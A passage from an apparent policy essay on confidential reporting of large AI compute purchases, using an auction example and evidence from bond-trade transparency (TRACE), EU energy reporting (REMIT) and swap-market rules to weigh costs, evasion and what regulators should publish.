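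Suppose buyers A, B and C each want one of two equal blocks of compute, sold in an auction where each winner pays the highest losing bid. A values a block at $10 million, B at $9 million and C at $7 million. A and C don't mind reporting, but B has a secret product that a rival could copy if it learned the dates of B's training run.

| | B's bid | Winners | Price of each block | Total value, less B's reporting cost |
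|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting | 9 | A and B | 7 | 19 |
| Reporting that would cost B 3 | 6 | A and C | 6 | 17 |
| Confidential reporting that costs B 0.5 | 8.5 | A and B | 7 | 18.5 |

If reporting would cost B $3 million, B bids only 6 and C takes its place. The total value falls by 2, because C gets 7 from a block that would have been worth 9 to B. With confidential reporting, which costs B only 0.5, B still wins and the loss is 0.5. The general rule is

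loss = the smaller of B's reporting cost and the gap between B's value and C's

Competition therefore limits the loss. If C valued a block at 8.9, the loss could never exceed 0.1, however much B disliked reporting, but it could reach 7 if C valued the block at only 2. Few companies bid for the largest blocks of compute, so the gap between the last winner and the next bidder may be wide for those blocks, which are also the ones governments most want reports on.

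The rule applies when reporting burdens one buyer more than others. If reporting cost each of the three buyers 3, they would all bid 3 less, A and B would still win, and the price would fall from 7 to 4. The winners would be as well off as before, and the seller would receive 6 less. Reporting changes who gets the chips mostly through uneven costs, such as the loss of a valuable secret, rather than costs that every buyer bears equally, such as filling in a form.

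B's loss may also be larger than society's. If a rival learns B's dates and releases its own model sooner, the rival gains some of the sales that B loses, and customers get a new model earlier. B will still base its bid on its own full loss of $3 million.

Nobody has measured what reporting would really cost a compute buyer. Economists have, however, studied disclosure in other markets.

### Published bond trades

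Since July 2002, US dealers have had to report their corporate bond trades to TRACE, a system run by the industry's regulator, now called FINRA. Dealers had to report trades in all eligible bonds from the start, but FINRA published the trades in stages, starting with the largest and safest bonds and reaching most of the riskiest in February 2005.

The stages let economists compare bonds whose trades had just become public with bonds whose status hadn't changed. If trading costs fell by 10 cents for newly published bonds and by 3 cents for the others over the same months, they would attribute the 7-cent difference to publication. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2019) applied this method, called difference-in-differences, to the later stages, for which dealers' records were available from before and after publication.

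An earlier study, *Transparency and Liquidity* (Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri, 2007), made a more controlled comparison. FINRA chose 120 bonds with a middling credit rating to have their trades published early, and the study compared the most actively traded of these with similar bonds whose trades stayed private. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market-Making* (Lewis and Schwert, 2021) controlled for credit risk more strictly than Asquith and colleagues did, by comparing bonds with the same current rating and size that the same dealer was trading at the same time.

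In November 2012, FINRA began publishing trades in mortgage-backed securities as well. *Transparency and Dealer Networks* (Schultz and Song, 2018) examines the months before and after the change.

| Study | Effect on trading costs or dealers' profits | Effect on trading activity |
|---|---|---|
| Asquith and colleagues | Cost of a dealer's purchase and resale down 18.5% | Number of trades down 11.7%; no significant change in volume |
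| Goldstein and colleagues | Costs down, except for very large trades and rarely traded bonds | No increase in volume |
| Lewis and Schwert | Dealers' average profits down about 24% | Volume up |
| Schultz and Song | Costs down about 18% | Trades between dealers down about 17%; little change in trades with customers |

In all the studies, publishing prices made trading cheaper for most customers. Asquith and colleagues estimate that customers saved about $600 million a year, mostly at the expense of dealers, who could no longer charge as much to customers who didn't know the going price. Compute buyers who have to ask for private quotes are in much the same position, so they would probably benefit from published prices too.

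The true saving might be larger. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, an early before-and-after study, found that costs fell by about 50% for bonds covered by TRACE and 20% for other bonds. If publication also lowered costs for the comparison bonds, difference-in-differences understates its effect. But the 50% may include the effects of other changes in the market, so it is less reliable than the smaller estimates.

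The effect on trading activity is less clear. Asquith and colleagues found that trades in the riskiest group of bonds fell by 71.1%, even though those bonds became 22.9% cheaper to trade. Small trades accounted for the drop, which is the opposite of what TRACE's supporters had predicted. After controlling for credit risk, Lewis and Schwert found that volume rose. Publishing prices may therefore not increase trading in a compute market.

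Publication may also reduce the reward for research. Lewis and Schwert found that once a bond's trades were public, its price was a worse guide to whether the issuer would default within two years. They suggest that investors did less research because others could quickly learn from their trades. Similarly, a developer might spend months finding out that a neglected type of chip is good for training, only for the chip's price to jump once the developer's first purchase was made public.

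TRACE doesn't publish customers' names, however, and it initially withholds the exact size of large trades. The public at first learns only that a trade was above $5 million for a safe bond, or above $1 million for a risky one. Until 2006, FINRA also waited two or four business days before publishing large trades in some risky bonds that rarely changed hands. A compute regulator could publish the price, chip type and length of each contract, give the quantity only as "more than 1,000 chips", and leave out the buyer's name and the dates. It would need to be more careful than FINRA, because a bond trade is already over when the public hears of it, while a compute contract describes work the buyer has yet to do.

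These studies can't show what confidential reporting costs, because all the corporate bonds became reportable on the same day and there are no systematic records from before then. The mortgage study only hints that the benefit came from publishing prices rather than from giving them to a regulator. FINRA's trade records in that market begin in May 2011, about 18 months before publication, yet customers' costs fell when the prices became public.

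### Energy trades reported to a regulator

Wholesale energy is a closer comparison for confidential reporting. The EU's REMIT rules require traders to send details of their transactions to ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency, and to publish inside information, such as an unexpected power-plant failure. According to Europex, the association of European energy exchanges, the rules cover private deals as well as trades on exchanges.

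ACER's systems process more than 30 million records a day, according to its *REMIT Quarterly Q1 2025*. Reports of large compute contracts would be a tiny fraction of that. Regulators also act on suspicious trades. *REMIT Quarterly Q4 2025* reports 456 possible breaches under review at the end of 2025 and a €1 million fine that Spain's regulator imposed on a company for trying to manipulate gas prices.

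The paperwork may be cheap. When the UK government introduced its version of the rules, it expected them to cost businesses at most £205,000 in the first year and £66,000 a year after that. It later found no evidence on whether these estimates were right, so they are only a rough guide. Compute reports would need more explanation than energy trades, but even $200,000 per report would add only about 0.1% to the $162 million rent for 32,000 H100s over 90 days. The small biological model described earlier needs about $162,000 of compute, so a $200,000 report would cost more than the compute itself. This is a good reason to set a high reporting threshold or to make reports on small purchases very simple.

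It is harder to say whether REMIT made trading itself more expensive. Russo, de Menezes and Urga (2016), in *Liquidity in the NBP Forward Market*, studied contracts for British gas to be delivered the following month, using data from a broker that handled about a third of the trades. They measured how far the price of each trade was from the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. This gap averaged 0.302% before REMIT came into force in December 2011 and 0.317% afterwards. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the gap varied more from day to day after REMIT.

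The study's data, however, end in December 2014, before the reporting duty began in October 2015. Traders knew that reporting was coming, so the study may capture their preparations, but not the effects of reporting itself. It also had no comparison market to separate the effects of REMIT from other changes in the gas trade. More recently, ACER recorded growth in trading on organised markets during 2025, driven by natural gas. Reporting evidently hasn't destroyed those markets, though changes in demand could easily hide a moderate cost.

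Energy markets also offer a reason not to publish everything at once. Valitov and Maier (2018) point out that keeping a power-plant failure secret, at least for a while, may save money, because competitors can't use the news to adjust their bids. If a fire closed a data centre with 30,000 chips and the owner had to announce it immediately, other providers could raise their prices before the owner found replacements for its customers. A confidential report would let officials know about the fire without alerting competitors.

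### Moving trade out of sight

If the law covered only auctions, B in the earlier example could instead buy a similar block by private contract, at an extra cost of perhaps $1 million for finding a seller and negotiating. The total value would then be 18 instead of 17, so the economic damage would be smaller, but nobody would report B's purchase. A low measured cost can therefore mean that buyers have found a way around the rule.

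Companies sometimes leave markets that make them disclose more. In 1999, US regulators began to require companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small firms' shares, to file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of those that hadn't filed before, 74% left the market instead of complying, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal. Most moved to a less regulated market called the Pink Sheets. Bushee and Leuz, whose paper *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* is the source of those figures, concluded that the costs had driven smaller firms out. Filing full public accounts is much more burdensome than confidentially reporting a purchase, so a compute rule should drive away fewer buyers. But it would drive away some if a similar product were available in another market without the reporting requirement.

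Trade can also move abroad. Interest-rate swaps are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. In February 2014, US law began requiring American traders to trade common swaps on electronic platforms, where customers could compare several dealers' prices. *Centralized trading, transparency and interest rate swap market liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2016) found that trading conditions for the affected dollar swaps improved by 12% to 19% relative to a comparison group, saving customers about $3 million to $6 million a day.

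In euro swaps, by contrast, trades between American and foreign dealers fell from 20% of volume to 5%, because banks with offices on both continents moved their trades with one another to their European branches. Benos and colleagues think the banks wanted to keep control over whom they traded with. Dollar trading stayed in the US, probably because too much of the market was there to move. The American rule changed how dealers traded as well as what they reported, so a reporting duty alone would probably push less trade abroad.

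Moving a training run to another country is harder than moving a swap, which a bank can do by booking it at a different branch. A buyer who wants 32,000 connected chips has to find a building that contains them, and in a shortage few foreign providers will have that many free. But over several years, investors can build new data centres where the rules are lighter. The EU reduces this problem by applying its reporting duty to any developer that puts a large enough model on the European market, wherever it was trained.

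For now, American developers could avoid a rule more easily at home, by switching from auctions to private contracts or from renting compute to leasing equipment. Lawmakers can prevent much of this by covering every large transfer of compute, whatever the form of the deal, as REMIT does for energy. They would also have to cover owners' use of their own chips, or reporting would give the richest developers another reason to build instead of rent.

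### Who should see what

The evidence favours publishing prices and keeping buyers' plans confidential. An overseer needs names, quantities and dates, but would gain little from making them public. Publication would mainly help rivals, and would raise B's cost from 0.5 back to 3.

This depends on B trusting the regulator to keep B's secrets. If B sees a one in six chance of a leak that would cost it $3 million, it will treat the report as a cost of $0.5 million even if no leak happens. If better protection, such as the code numbers or encrypted totals described earlier, lowered B's estimate to one in 30, the expected cost would fall to $0.1 million. Better protection can therefore improve the allocation of chips as well as protect buyers.

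A government could measure the cost of confidential reporting by introducing it in stages, as FINRA did with publication. It could require reports from some providers in the first year and from all of them in the second, then compare prices, bids and how many customers left. Customers might switch to providers that didn't yet have to report, which would exaggerate the measured cost, so it would be better to assign whole regions or chip types to each stage.

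Such a trial could work for medium-sized customers because there are many of them. Officials would learn little from it about frontier developers, which are so few that one company's decision to build its own data centre could outweigh everything else in the results. When a frontier developer began to lease or build its own clusters, officials would have to examine that case individually and ask whether it did so to avoid reporting or had planned to anyway.
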